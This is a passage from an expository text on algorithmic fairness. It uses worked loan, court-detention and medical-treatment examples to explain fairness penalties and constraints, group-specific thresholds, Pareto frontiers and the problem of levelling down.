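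Giving a group extra weight favours it but doesn't guarantee it any particular share of the places. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) instead subtracts a penalty for unequal treatment. Its example is a hypothetical programme of free rides to court in Santa Clara County, California, where missing a court date can lead to arrest. The paper uses 22,283 cases from the county's public defender and assumes that a ride costs $5 a mile and always gets the client to court.

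A programme that used $80,000 to maximise court appearances would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live further from the courthouse. The proposed utility is the value of the rides and appearances, minus a weight λ times the gap between each group's average spending and the overall average. The county ignores the gap when λ = 0 and gives up more appearances to narrow it as λ rises.

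Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also asked 136 Americans to divide rides between Black and white residents of an imaginary town where Black residents lived further away. Most were willing to give up some court appearances to provide more rides to Black residents. Among both Democrats and Republicans, the average choice was close to an equal split, but individual answers varied widely within each party. A strict rule of equal shares would therefore match the average but go against what many respondents wanted, though the survey doesn't show whether those respondents were right.

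Putting fairness in the utility also helps when the facts are uncertain. Dimitrakakis, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Fairness*, maximise

(1 − λ) × expected utility − λ × expected unfairness

where unfairness measures how far error rates depend on group membership, and the expectation covers every model of the world that the decision maker thinks possible. Suppose a bank has two equally probable models. According to one, its rule accepts 20 percentage points more of the repayers in group A than in group B, and according to the other, 20 points fewer. A bank that averaged the two models first would see no gap, although it is certain to be treating one group worse. The expected gap is 20 points.

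A strict constraint can fail in such cases. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that the only rule with equal error rates under every possible model may be a trivial one that ignores the features, such as the same lottery for everyone. This can happen even if each model alone would permit a more useful rule. A penalty lets the bank choose a rule that is nearly fair under the likely models and not extremely unfair under the others.

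### What each approach gives up

Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, describe a planner who chooses rules for society without knowing which group they will belong to. The planner calculates each group's expected utility, applies a function φ to it, and averages the results. If φ is a straight line, only the total matters, not how it is divided between the groups. If φ flattens out as utility rises, the planner also cares about inequality. With φ(u) = √u, for example, the planner prefers utilities of 2 and 2 to 1 and 3, although the totals are equal.

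Suppose that 80% of one group of patients and 20% of an equally large second group need a treatment, and that doctors can observe only which group a patient belongs to. Correct decisions are worth 1 and mistakes 0:

| Rule | Expected utility, high-need group | Expected utility, low-need group |
|---|---|---|
| **Treat only the high-need group** | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Treat everyone** | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Treat a random half of each group** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

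The planner chooses the first rule, however much they care about inequality. Requiring equal error rates excludes that rule, because doctors who see only a patient's group can equalise the rates only by treating the same share of each group. Every remaining rule has an average utility of 0.5. Liang and Lu prove that for any planner of this kind and any of the standard constraints on selection or error rates, the two approaches choose differently in some population. They conclude that the constraints need a new justification, but not that the constraints are mistaken.

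The example is less one-sided than the table suggests. Under the planner's rule, every patient in the high-need group who needs treatment gets it, but nobody in the low-need group does. This inequality shows up in the error rates, which compare people with the same need, but not in the planner's formula, which averages over everyone in a group. In the terms of fair equality of chances, the planner counts a correct decision as the benefit and uses no justifier, while the constraint of equal error rates is based on treatment as the benefit and need as the justifier.

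A planner who includes fairness in the utility can take account of the size of each gain and loss, which a constraint on rates cannot. The planner must then choose the weights, and with any finite weight, a large enough gain elsewhere outweighs any unfairness, an exchange that a constraint forbids. Liang and Lu point out that one can write a constraint as an infinite penalty, so the mathematical difference is small. Under a constraint, the decision maker still maximises expected utility, but chooses from fewer rules and usually ends up with lower expected utility.

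The practical difference is larger, because a private bank has no reason of its own to adopt a planner's weights. A regulator can compare lending rates without knowing what the bank values. Rambachan and colleagues recommend that regulators require firms to disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule. In their model, this eliminates discrimination by firms for which applicants' characteristics relate to productivity in the same way. But the model assumes that the groups do not differ on average once one accounts for these characteristics, and that the regulator wants only to prevent discrimination.

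The welfare approach also assumes that people agree on which outcome matters. Rambachan and colleagues mention a medical tool that produced large racial disparities because it predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their health. No weight on equity would have corrected the choice of outcome. Constraints that use Y also depend on this choice, since error rates calculated for the wrong outcome can be equal even when ill patients are treated unequally.

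### One kidney and a coin

A penalty for unequal treatment can also conflict with the axioms behind expected utility. Suppose Santa Clara County can afford one ride and has two clients, one from each group. The ride would cost the same and do as much good for either client. Giving it to either one outright incurs the penalty, but tossing a coin does not, because expected spending on the two groups is then equal. The county therefore prefers the coin toss to either option, which violates the independence axiom. One client still goes without a ride however the coin lands. If there were thousands of clients, random allocation would make actual spending on the groups nearly equal, and the county could value that result like any other.

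The economist John Harsanyi accepted what the axioms imply here. His 1955 theorem concerns a planner who ranks lotteries over what happens to everyone. If the planner and all the people affected have preferences that satisfy the expected utility axioms, and the planner is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is, then the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

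Suppose Ann and Bob both need the only available kidney, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and the planner gives them equal weight. Giving it to Ann has a total utility of 1. Tossing a coin has an expected total of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the planner is indifferent. The possible results show the role of independence:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Give it to Ann** | Ann gets it | Ann gets it |
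| **Toss the coin** | Ann gets it | Bob gets it |

The options differ only in who gets the kidney if the coin lands tails, and the planner does not mind which of the two people gets it. A planner who satisfies the independence axiom therefore cannot prefer either option.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin for the kidney is better than giving it to Ann because it is fairer, since Bob has as strong a claim and the toss gives him a chance. A dislike of unequal results does not explain this judgement, because only one person gets the kidney either way. If the planner applies φ(u) = √u to what Ann and Bob end up with, both options score an average of 0.5. If the planner applies φ to each person's expected utility instead, the coin toss scores about 0.71 and giving the kidney to Ann scores 0.5. Only the second calculation supports Diamond's judgement, and it violates independence.

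Diamond is concerned with each person's own chance, which group fairness criteria do not protect. John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that group criteria do not apply this principle, as the philosopher Sune Holm claims they do, because they do not equalise individuals' chances. In the loan example, 240 of the 600 would-be repayers in group B have p = 0.4 and no chance of a loan. Error rates could be equal across groups even if some repayers in each group were certain to get a loan and others certain to be refused.

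Suppose a planner prefers tossing a coin to giving the kidney straight to Ann, and the coin lands heads. The planner can again either give Ann the kidney or toss a coin, and so seems to have the same reason to toss again, and so on without end. The obvious answer is that Bob has already had his chance. If that is right, how good the result is depends partly on what happened before anyone received the kidney.

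Broome's reply to Diamond uses the same idea. He counts unfairness as part of the outcome, so "Ann gets the kidney and Bob never had a chance" is a different and worse outcome than "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss". If the unfairness harms Bob by 0.1, giving Ann the kidney without a toss is worth 0.9 in total and the toss is worth 1, so the planner can prefer the toss and still maximise expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome makes a similar argument for transitivity, that if the context of a choice affects an option, the option's description should include that context.

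Critics object that adding fairness to the results, like adding regret to the Allais results, lets the axioms permit any choice. A planner who tossed coins only on Tuesdays could claim that a kidney won on a Tuesday is a different result. Broome would answer, as with regret, that two results differ only if the difference justifies a preference between them. Fairness has a better claim to pass this test than the day of the week, because Bob can reasonably complain that nobody considered him. But fairness passes only if we have already decided that it matters, so the axioms can't settle the dispute between Harsanyi and Diamond.

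The richer descriptions also make the theorem harder to apply. It requires the planner to rank every lottery over the possible results, including those that give a single result for certain. But "Bob gets the kidney by winning a fair toss" cannot be certain, since he might have lost. Even if one accepts such impossible options, the theorem does not determine how much the unfairness counts. The axioms allow a planner to put Bob's harm at 0 and be indifferent to the toss, or to put it at 0.1 and give up as much as a tenth of the kidney's value to hold the toss.

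## What is the best decision rule once fairness is required?

If a bank does not value fairness, a regulator may impose a *fairness constraint*, such as equal selection rates for two social groups. For most fairness criteria, the best rule that meets the constraint is again a threshold on p, with a different threshold for each group.

### Two groups of 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans. As before, a repaid loan brings the bank 100, a default costs it 400, and a refusal brings 0:

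| | p = 0.95 | p = 0.85 | p = 0.70 | p = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected gain per loan** | 75 | 25 | −50 | −150 |
| **Applicants in group 1** | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| **Applicants in group 2** | 200 | 200 | 300 | 300 |

Without a constraint, the bank lends to everyone above 0.8, which is 700 people in group 1 and 400 in group 2, with an expected total of 57,500. The selection rates are 70% and 40%, a gap of 30 percentage points.

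If a regulator requires equal selection rates, the bank could lend to 300 more people in group 2, but these have p = 0.70 and would lose the bank 50 each, or 15,000 in all. Or it could refuse the 300 people in group 1 with p = 0.85, giving up 25 each, or 7,500 in all. Refusing them is cheaper, so the bank lends to 400 people in each group and expects to make 50,000, without approving anyone new in group 2.

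The same constraint would have the opposite effect if the applicants near the threshold were different. If the 300 people in group 2 had p = 0.77 instead of 0.70, lending to them would cost only 15 each, or 4,500 in all, and the bank would raise group 2's rate to 70%. It would also do this if group 2 had only 100 applicants in the same proportions, because matching group 1's rate would then take 30 extra loans at a cost of 1,500.

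### Deriving the thresholds

A *Lagrange multiplier*, a standard tool for problems with constraints, replaces the constraint with a charge. Let A₁ and A₂ be the numbers of loans in the two groups. The groups are the same size, so equal selection rates mean A₁ = A₂. Choose a number λ and maximise, without any constraint,

expected utility − λ × (A₁ − A₂)

If the rule that maximises this expression has A₁ = A₂, it solves the original problem. The last term is zero for every rule that meets the constraint, so no such rule can have a higher expected utility.

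The expression is a sum over applicants, so the bank can decide each case separately. A loan has an expected gain of (B + C) × (p − t), where t is the ordinary threshold. The multiplier subtracts λ from this gain in group 1 and adds λ to it in group 2. The bank should therefore lend when

p > t + λ/(B + C) in group 1

p > t − λ/(B + C) in group 2

With t = 0.8, B + C = 500 and λ = 30, the thresholds are 0.86 and 0.74. The bank lends to 400 people in each group, which matches the result of the direct comparison. It lends to the same people for any λ between 25 and 50. With λ = 0, both thresholds return to 0.8.

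If the groups differ in size, the threshold moves further in the smaller group. One more loan changes a group's selection rate by 1 divided by its number of applicants, so each decision in a small group closes more of the gap.

Now suppose the regulator requires equal approval rates only among applicants who would repay. On average, 825 people in group 1 and 720 in group 2 would repay, and the unconstrained rule approves 77% and 50% of them. A loan to someone with probability p adds p to the expected number of approved repayers, so the charge must be proportional to p. It works like a change in the value of a repaid loan, lowering B by m₁ in group 1 and raising it by m₂ in group 2:

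p > C/(C + B − m₁) in group 1

p > C/(C + B + m₂) in group 2

At the solution, a repaid loan counts as about 71 in group 1 and 134 in group 2, and the thresholds are 0.85 and 0.75. The bank is indifferent between lending and not lending to the 300 people in group 1 with p = 0.85. It lends to about 38 of them, chosen at random, which makes the approval rate among would-be repayers 50% in both groups. The bank's expected utility is about 50,956.

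Equal error rates also require equal approval rates among would-be defaulters. The best rule then lends to about 53 of the 300 people in group 1 with p = 0.85 and 16 of the 300 in group 2 with p = 0.70. It approves about 52% of would-be repayers and 16% of would-be defaulters in each group. The results are as follows:

| Requirement | Loans in group 1 | Loans in group 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
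| **None** | 700 | 400 | 57,500 |
| **Equal approval rates among would-be repayers** | 438 | 400 | 50,956 |
| **Equal error rates** | 453 | 416 | 50,533 |
| **Equal selection rates** | 400 | 400 | 50,000 |

The random choices are necessary only because many applicants here share the same p. If nearly everyone had a different p, the bank could meet either single-rate requirement by setting two thresholds precisely.

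### The price of a percentage point

Equal selection rates close a gap of 30 percentage points and cost the bank 7,500, or 250 per point. The cost per point is constant because closing each point means refusing ten more people in group 1, and the bank expects to gain 25 from accepting each of them. If the bank narrowed the gap only to 10 points, it would expect 52,500. The highest-utility rules for each gap from 0 to 30 points form the *Pareto frontier* for the example, the set of rules for which neither utility nor fairness can improve without the other getting worse.

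A bank that subtracted more than 250 from its utility for each point of the gap would choose equal rates without any regulator. At 300 per point, the unconstrained rule is worth 57,500 − 9,000 = 48,500, less than the 50,000 from lending equally. At 200 per point, the unconstrained rule is worth 51,500, so the bank keeps the gap. Above 250 per point, the constraint and the penalty lead to the same decisions, and both maximise expected utility with a suitable table.

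The price of narrowing the gap depends on who applies. If the 300 people in group 2 had p = 0.77, each point of reduction would cost 150. A regulator who imposes the same constraint on many banks therefore makes some pay more than others for the same reduction in inequality. A fixed penalty would leave different gaps at different banks. If the constraint instead requires equal approval rates among applicants who would repay, the price in the original example is about 243 per point.

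### The first results

The computer scientists Hardt, Price and Srebro studied these rules before anyone had mapped the whole frontier. Their 2016 paper, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed requiring equal error rates across groups, or only equal approval rates among people who would repay, a weaker requirement they named "equal opportunity". They showed how to meet either requirement by adjusting an existing model's decisions, without retraining it. The adjusted rule is the best possible fair rule if the model's predictions are the best possible. When the predictions are slightly off, the extra loss is at most proportional to a measure of the error.

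For equal opportunity, one fixed threshold per group is enough. Equal error rates are harder to achieve because each group's threshold has to match two rates at once. As a lender lowers a group's threshold, it approves more repayers and more defaulters, and the two approval rates trace a curve. The curves for two groups may not cross at any useful point. But a lender can reach points below a curve by choosing at random between two thresholds, so it can always find a pair of rates that every group can achieve. The group with the least accurate predictions limits how good that pair can be.

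Hardt and colleagues measured the costs on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default. For this lender, a loan to a defaulter is about 4.6 times as costly as refusing someone who would have paid:

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| **Same score cut-off for everyone** | 99.3% |
| **Equal opportunity** | 92.8% |
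| **Equal error rates** | 80.2% |
| **Equal selection rates** | 69.8% |

The three fairness requirements come in the same order as in the loan example. The lender who reaches the maximum uses one threshold for p, which means a different score cut-off for each group, because the same score corresponded to different default rates in different groups.

These percentages illustrate the method and don't forecast a real lender's losses. Someone counts as a defaulter in the data if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account. An 18% default rate by this measure corresponds to about 2% on individual new loans. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it shows the difference between the criteria more clearly. They also see the cost as an incentive, since a lender bound by these rules can recover some of the lost profit by improving its predictions for the groups it now predicts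 badly.

A year later, in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved that thresholds are the best rules. They considered courts that detain some defendants before trial to prevent violent crime. If the harm of detaining one person is a fraction c of the benefit of preventing one violent crime, a court with no fairness constraint should detain anyone whose risk is above c. If detention rates must be equal across races, the best rule is a separate risk threshold for each race. The same is true if the rates must be equal only among people who would not commit a violent crime. It also holds if the rates only have to be within a chosen distance of each other.

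If detention rates must be equal, a court has to detain a fixed share of each group, so it does best to detain those at highest risk. For the other case, suppose a court detains one defendant with a risk of 0.2 and releases two with a risk of 0.6. On average, it detains 0.8 people who would have committed no violent crime and prevents 0.2 crimes. If it instead releases the first defendant and detains the other two, it still detains an average of 0.8 harmless people but prevents 1.2 crimes. Any rule that releases riskier people while detaining safer ones in the same group allows this kind of exchange.

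Corbett-Davies and colleagues then estimated the cost for 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with 30% of them detained under every rule:

| Requirement | Detainees who would be released if only safety counted | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal detention rates** | 17% | 9% |
| **Equal detention rates among people who would not reoffend violently** | 14% | 7% |
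| **Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions** | 10% | 4% |

With a single threshold, the court would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among those who committed no further violent crime, it would detain 32% and 14%. The increases in crime are relative to the safest rule the researchers could build, not to the county judges' actual decisions, so a court that adopted one of the constrained rules might still reduce crime. The figures also depend on the choice to detain 30% of defendants, which matches the share that COMPAS, the county's risk tool, rated as medium or high risk.

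Such conflicts can arise even when both groups are equally risky on average. Suppose everyone in one group of loan applicants has a repayment probability of p = 0.75, while in another group half have p = 0.95 and half have p = 0.55. Both groups repay 75% of the time, but a bank with a threshold of 0.8 lends to nobody in the first group and to half of the second.

### When the bank refuses its best applicants

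The results so far concern selection rates. In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) found the best rule when a decision must mean the same thing for every group, starting with the requirement for people who are accepted. For a bank, this means that the same share of borrowers in each group must repay.

Let v be the share of borrowers who repay. The bank's expected total is then

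(500 × v − 400) × number of loans

Once v is fixed, and as long as loans are profitable on average, the bank wants to make as many loans as possible. If v is higher than a group's overall repayment rate, the bank must refuse some of that group's weakest applicants, so it uses an ordinary threshold. If v is lower than the group's overall rate, lending to everyone would give too high a repayment rate, so the bank must refuse some of the group's best applicants. It lends to everyone in the group whose p is below some value and refuses the rest, a rule known as an *upper-bound threshold*.

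This does not happen in the example with 1,000 applicants per group. Under the unconstrained rule, 90.7% of borrowers in group 1 and 90% in group 2 repay. The bank can equalise these rates by lending to 25 more people in group 1 with p = 0.70, or by refusing 50 people in group 2 with p = 0.85. Either change costs the bank only 1,250 but widens the gap in selection rates, to 32.5 points in the first case and 35 in the second.

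Baumann and colleagues show how an upper-bound threshold can arise with a hypothetical bank that gains 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so that its ordinary threshold is 0.3. In one group 39% of applicants would repay, and in the other 60% would:

| Case | Group with 39% repayment | Group with 60% repayment | Share of borrowers who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No constraint** | Lend above 0.30 | Lend above 0.30 | 51% and 63% |
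| **Equal repayment rates, groups the same size** | Lend above 0.44 | Lend above 0.08 | 60% in both |
| **Equal repayment rates, second group a tenth as large** | Lend above 0.37 | Lend below 0.84 | 56% in both |

When the groups are the same size, the constraint makes loans harder to get for the group that repays less often and much easier to get for the other. When the group that repays more often is small, changing decisions in the large group costs the bank more, so the bank settles for a repayment rate of 56% among approved applicants in both groups. That is below the small group's overall rate of 60%, and the bank reaches it by refusing that group's most reliable applicants.

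They also applied the constraint to COMPAS data. In one version, missing a reoffender counts ten times as heavily as a wrongful detention, and the unconstrained threshold for detention is a risk of 0.15. Requiring Caucasian and non-Caucasian detainees to reoffend at the same rate moves the threshold to 0.27 for Caucasian defendants and 0.05 for everyone else, so the court would detain almost all the non-Caucasian defendants. In a later thesis, Baumann calls such constraints "supposedly fairness-enhancing" because they can leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

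Full equality in the meaning of decisions also requires equal repayment rates among the applicants the bank refuses. Suppose the bank has chosen a repayment rate for borrowers and made as many loans in each group as that rate allows. The repayment rates among refused applicants will usually differ between groups. To change the rate among one group's refused applicants without changing the rate among its borrowers, the bank has to make fewer loans in that group while keeping the borrowers' average p the same. For example, it could toss a coin for each applicant above the threshold and lend only on heads.

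Some refused applicants in that group will then have a higher p than some who get loans. Baumann and colleagues call this *within-group unfairness* and prove that it occurs in all but one group whenever the full requirement can be met. With many groups, the requirement may be impossible to meet.

### The whole frontier

Each of these theorems covers a particular fairness criterion, and most assume that the decision maker must meet it in full. Wilms and Heitz prove a result for a much wider range of fairness goals and for every degree of fairness. They compare the average benefit to decision subjects in each group, as the principle of fair equality of chances does, either among everyone or among people with the same Y or the same decision. A *fairness score* is any single number calculated from these group averages, such as the gap between two groups, the utility of the worst-off group, or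 a sum that gives extra weight to disadvantaged groups.

According to the theorem, every rule on the Pareto frontier applies a threshold to p within each group. The rule accepts people above the threshold if it is a lower bound, and people below it if it is an upper bound. The theorem holds for all rules, including randomised ones, however they are built.

The first step of the proof is to hold one group's average benefit fixed. If the group's rule is not a threshold, the decision maker can accept slightly more people with one value of p and slightly fewer with another, so that the average benefit stays the same and the decision maker's utility rises. Suppose the benefit is the loan itself, and a bank lends to 300 people in group 1 with p = 0.85 but to only 100 of the 400 with p = 0.95. Replacing one borrower with p = 0.85 with a refused applicant with p = 0.95 leaves the selection rate unchanged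 and raises the bank's utility by 50. Such exchanges remain possible until the rule is a threshold.

The result for one group extends to the whole population because the fairness score depends only on the groups' average benefits. Replacing one group's rule with the better threshold rule therefore leaves the score unchanged and raises the decision maker's utility, so the original rule wasn't on the frontier.

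The Lagrange multiplier gives a quicker way to see why thresholds appear. Accepting someone changes the decision maker's expected utility by (B + C) × p − C. If v₁₁, v₁₀, v₀₁ and v₀₀ are the entries in the person's own utility table, it changes their expected utility by

h(p) = p × (v₁₁ − v₀₁) + (1 − p) × (v₁₀ − v₀₀)

Both are straight lines in p. The best rule accepts a person when the first line minus a multiple of the second is positive. That difference is also a straight line, so it crosses zero at most once. If there is a crossing, it is the threshold, and the rule accepts people above it if the line slopes upwards and people below it if the line slopes downwards.

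### When the frontier favours people with lower p

When benefits are averaged over whole groups, upper bounds can appear only if h(p) changes sign between p = 0 and p = 1, so that the decision helps some people and harms others. If the benefit is the loan itself, h(p) is 1 for everyone, so only lower bounds appear, as in the earlier theorems.

Wilms and Heitz give an example that could describe a medical treatment. The decision maker gains 1 for treating someone who has the disease and loses 0.5 for treating someone who doesn't, so without a fairness requirement the best rule is to treat anyone whose probability of disease, p, is above 1/3. The patient gains 1 from the treatment if ill and loses 1 from its side effects if healthy, so the patient's expected benefit is positive only when p is above 0.5. The average p is 0.45 in one group and about 0.63 in the other. The fairness score is the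 difference in average benefit between the two groups.

One way to narrow the gap is to reduce the average benefit in the better-off group. The decision maker can do so by changing different patients' treatment:

| Change in the better-off group | Benefit removed | Utility lost by the decision maker | Loss per unit of benefit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start treating someone with p = 0.2** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
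| **Stop treating someone with p = 0.6** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.00 |
| **Stop treating someone with p = 0.95** | 0.9 | 0.925 | 1.03 |

As the gap narrows along the frontier, the best rule first treats people in the better-off group whom the treatment will probably harm, because this loses the least expected utility. Once everyone in that group is treated, the next smallest loss comes from withholding treatment from those in the group who need it most. At a gap of about 0.18, the decision maker treats everyone in the better-off group and those with p above 0.42 in the other. For any smaller gap, the best rule treats only people *below* some value of p in the better-off group.

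No hospital would accept such a rule. The theorem shows only how to reduce a particular score most efficiently, and this score falls when the better-off group becomes worse off. If the score were instead the utility of the worst-off group, harming the other group would not improve it. The decision maker would raise the threshold in the worse-off group from 1/3 towards 0.5, which spares patients a treatment that would probably harm them. The choice of score can therefore matter far more to patients than the choice of a point on the frontier.

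### Testing a system against the frontier

The frontier also provides a benchmark, since no system with the same features can do better. One finds it by trying a grid of lower and upper bounds for each group and keeping the combinations that no other combination beats on both utility and fairness. Wilms and Heitz tried about four million combinations for the medical example. The search requires only an estimate of how p is distributed within each group, which is easier to obtain than a prediction for each person. Applying a rule from the frontier, however, still requires good individual predictions.

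They tested the approach on the Adult Income dataset, which uses American census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured utility by accuracy and fairness by the gap in selection rates between groups. They trained a simple model on 5,000 records without the protected attribute, applied 100 thresholds per group to its predictions, and evaluated the results on 40,222 other records. They then compared the results with those of a method by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente, which trains a series of models to balance accuracy against fairness and never uses group membership in its decisions.

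The threshold rules did better along the whole frontier. They were more accurate even at the point where fairness is ignored and both groups should have the same threshold of 0.5, so their access to group membership does not fully explain the advantage. Liu and Vicente's method was less accurate at that point because it replaced the sharp threshold with a gradual rise in the chance of acceptance.

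More surprisingly, at a gap of 5 percentage points, Liu and Vicente's method had in effect learned a lower threshold for one group and a higher one for the other. It could do this without access to group membership because other features carried enough information about the group. Wilms and Heitz expect any method designed to find the best trade-offs to behave this way if its structure allows, but they call their evidence anecdotal because it comes from one dataset and one competing method.

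The theorem has two acknowledged limits. It covers one fairness score at a time, so it does not apply to equal error rates or to full equality in the meaning of decisions, each of which combines two requirements. It also assumes that everyone in a group has the same utility table. This assumption fails for a bank if its loans differ in size or interest rate, or if a refusal would harm some applicants much more than others.

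### Looking at the trade-offs before choosing a rule

A frontier shows which rules are efficient but not which one to choose. *First-See-Then-Design* proposes that the people involved should see the available trade-offs before anyone sets a constraint. It defines separate utilities for the decision maker, the decision subjects and a social planner, whose utility measures how benefits are divided between groups. It then evaluates many rules and plots the decision maker's utility against the planner's.

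On a German credit dataset, the lender's utility depended heavily on the planner's idea of fairness. Rules with separate thresholds kept about 98% of the lender's maximum utility when the planner wanted the worst-off group to do as well as possible, but the lender kept less than 75% when the planner wanted no gap between groups. A regulator who demanded equality without seeing these figures might not have known how much more of the lender's utility the other goal would preserve.

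The example with 1,000 applicants per group shows that the cheaper goal doesn't always help the worst-off group. If the benefit is a loan, refusing people in group 1 does nothing for group 2. To help group 2, the bank has to lend to its members with p = 0.70. This costs 500 for each percentage point added to group 2's selection rate, twice as much as closing the gap by refusing people in group 1.

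*First-See-Then-Design* also finds that randomised rules can offer better trade-offs than thresholds. Its randomised rules raise the chance of acceptance gradually as p increases. It compares sets of rules by the share of a rectangle, between a poor reference point and an ideal one, that their frontier covers. For a planner who wants to minimise the gap, the shares on test data were as follows:

| Dataset | Same rule for all: threshold | Same rule for all: randomised | Separate rules: threshold | Separate rules: randomised |
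|---|---|---|---|---|
| **German credit** | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| **Home Credit loans** | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| **Sepsis treatment** | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Randomising made almost no difference for a planner concerned with the worst-off group. In the paper's theory, this is due to the shape of the frontier. Choosing at random between two rules averages their results, which helps only where the frontier for fixed thresholds bends inwards. According to the paper, this happens for the gap-minimising planner when the decision maker's gain from a good outcome is much larger than the loss from a bad one. For the planner concerned with the worst-off group, the decision maker's interests must also conflict with those of at least one group.

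The advantage of randomised rules can be reconciled with Wilms and Heitz's proof that no randomised rule can beat the best thresholds, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Wilms and Heitz allow upper bounds, which accept people below a threshold, while *First-See-Then-Design* considers only thresholds that accept people above them. *First-See-Then-Design* also lets utilities vary with the applicant and uses estimated probabilities and limited data. Where Wilms and Heitz's assumptions hold, the apparent advantage of separate randomised rules should disappear once upper bounds are allowed.

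Their theorem does not cover a decision maker who has to use the same rule for every group, and here randomising can help. Suppose the bank in the loan example may consider only p. The thresholds available to it give these results:

| Lend to | Gap in selection rates | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone above 0.8** | 30 points | 57,500 |
| **Everyone above 0.9** | 20 points | 45,000 |
| **Nobody** | 0 | 0 |
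| **Everyone** | 0 | −27,500 |

If the regulator allows a gap of at most 10 points, the best fixed threshold refuses everybody. The bank could meet the limit and expect 22,500 by lending to a random half of the people with p = 0.95, or 52,500 by using separate thresholds for the two groups. If the regulator allows no gap, random lending does not help either, because every rule based on p alone that leaves no gap either lends to nobody or loses money. The bank can still expect 50,000 with separate thresholds.

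## Can it be right to use different thresholds for different groups?

Separate thresholds are the cheapest way for a bank to meet most fairness constraints, but they lead to decisions that are hard to defend to the people affected. To equalise selection rates in the example with 1,000 applicants per group, the bank refused 300 people in group 1 and lent to 200 people in group 2. All 500 had a repayment probability of 0.85, so only their group explains why the bank treated them differently.

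### Equal risk, unequal treatment

A refused applicant in group 1 can argue that fairness should rule out different thresholds, because a single threshold treats people alike if they are equally likely to repay. The refused applicants did nothing to cause the gap between the groups, yet closing it means denying them loans.

This objection assumes that p is equally reliable for both groups. Suppose the bank has few records of group 2 and predicts 0.75 for members who repay 85% of the time. With a threshold of 0.8 for everyone, it refuses them and lends to people in group 1 who are no more likely to repay. A lower threshold for group 2's predictions would treat equal risks alike. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, prove that a bank that underestimates a disadvantaged group lends to too few of its members, whether or not it has to select both groups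 at the same rate. They conclude that such errors strengthen the case for fairness constraints. But if the bank can correct its predictions, it can go back to using one threshold.

The recorded outcomes can also be biased. *Cherry on the Cake* (Favier and Calders, 2024) mentions experiments in which researchers deliberately add bias to a dataset. Models trained to be fair on the distorted data then predict the undistorted outcomes better. In such cases, fairness appears to reduce accuracy because the records are biased.

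Another reply is that p is accurate, but members of group 2 may repay less often because past discrimination left them with lower wages and smaller savings. Favier and Calders find it acceptable to apply different standards to compensate for such a history. Statistics alone can't support this reply, since 30% of borrowers with p = 0.70 default whatever the cause. It requires a moral argument that society owes the group something and that the bank or its other customers should pay. Even then, it supports lending to more people in group 2 but not refusing people in group 1, since refusing them compensates nobody.

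### Equality that helps nobody

With equal selection rates, 300 people in group 1 lose their loans and no one in group 2 gains one. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, a term associated with Derek Parfit's criticism of equality as an aim in itself.

Viviano and Bradic (2020) point out in *Fair Policy Targeting* that if unfairness is the difference between two groups' average gains from a treatment, treating nobody is perfectly fair. They propose first discarding every policy that could be improved for one group without making the other worse off, then choosing the fairest of the rest.

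Suppose a programme can treat 1,000 people in total from two groups of 1,000 each, and treatment is worth 2 to each member of one group and 4 to each member of the other. The groups gain equally if the programme treats nobody, or if it treats 667 people in the first group and 333 in the second, which gives each group an average gain of about 1.33. Viviano and Bradic's method selects the second policy, even though giving all the places to the group that gains more would produce a total of 4,000 instead of about 2,667. They designed the method for health and welfare programmes, which aim to benefit the people treated. A bank has other aims, so it would also need a limit on its losses.

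A regulator can avoid levelling down by choosing a criterion that improves only when the worse-off group does. A *maximin* criterion makes the worst-off group's average benefit as high as possible, and a *sufficientarian* one requires every group to reach a minimum level. Wilms and Heitz include both in their theorem. With the loan as the benefit, the results for the 1,000 applicants in each group are as follows:

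| Requirement | Loans in group 1 | Loans in group 2 | Bank's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 700 | 400 | 57,500 |
| **Equal selection rates** | 400 | 400 | 50,000 |
| **At least half of each group** | 700 | 500 | 52,500 |
| **Highest possible rate in the worse-off group, at a cost of up to 7,500** | 700 | 550 | 50,000 |

For what it would cost to equalize the rates, the bank could instead make 150 extra loans in group 2 without taking any away from group 1. The rates would still differ by 15 percentage points. The thresholds would also still differ, so the 200 people in group 1 with p = 0.70 could complain that the bank refused them and accepted equally risky people in group 2, although it would have refused them without the constraint too.

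### Choosing worse candidates on purpose

Favier and Calders describe a university that must show that the men and women it admits are equally likely to graduate. The women graduate more often because the university sets a higher standard for them. Suppose it admits 100 women, of whom 90 graduate, while 70% of the men do. It could lower the standard for women and admit another 200 with a 60% chance of graduating, which would bring the women's overall graduation rate down to 70%. Or it could admit about 29 women who are certain to drop out. The second option also satisfies the rule, with fewer students to teach.

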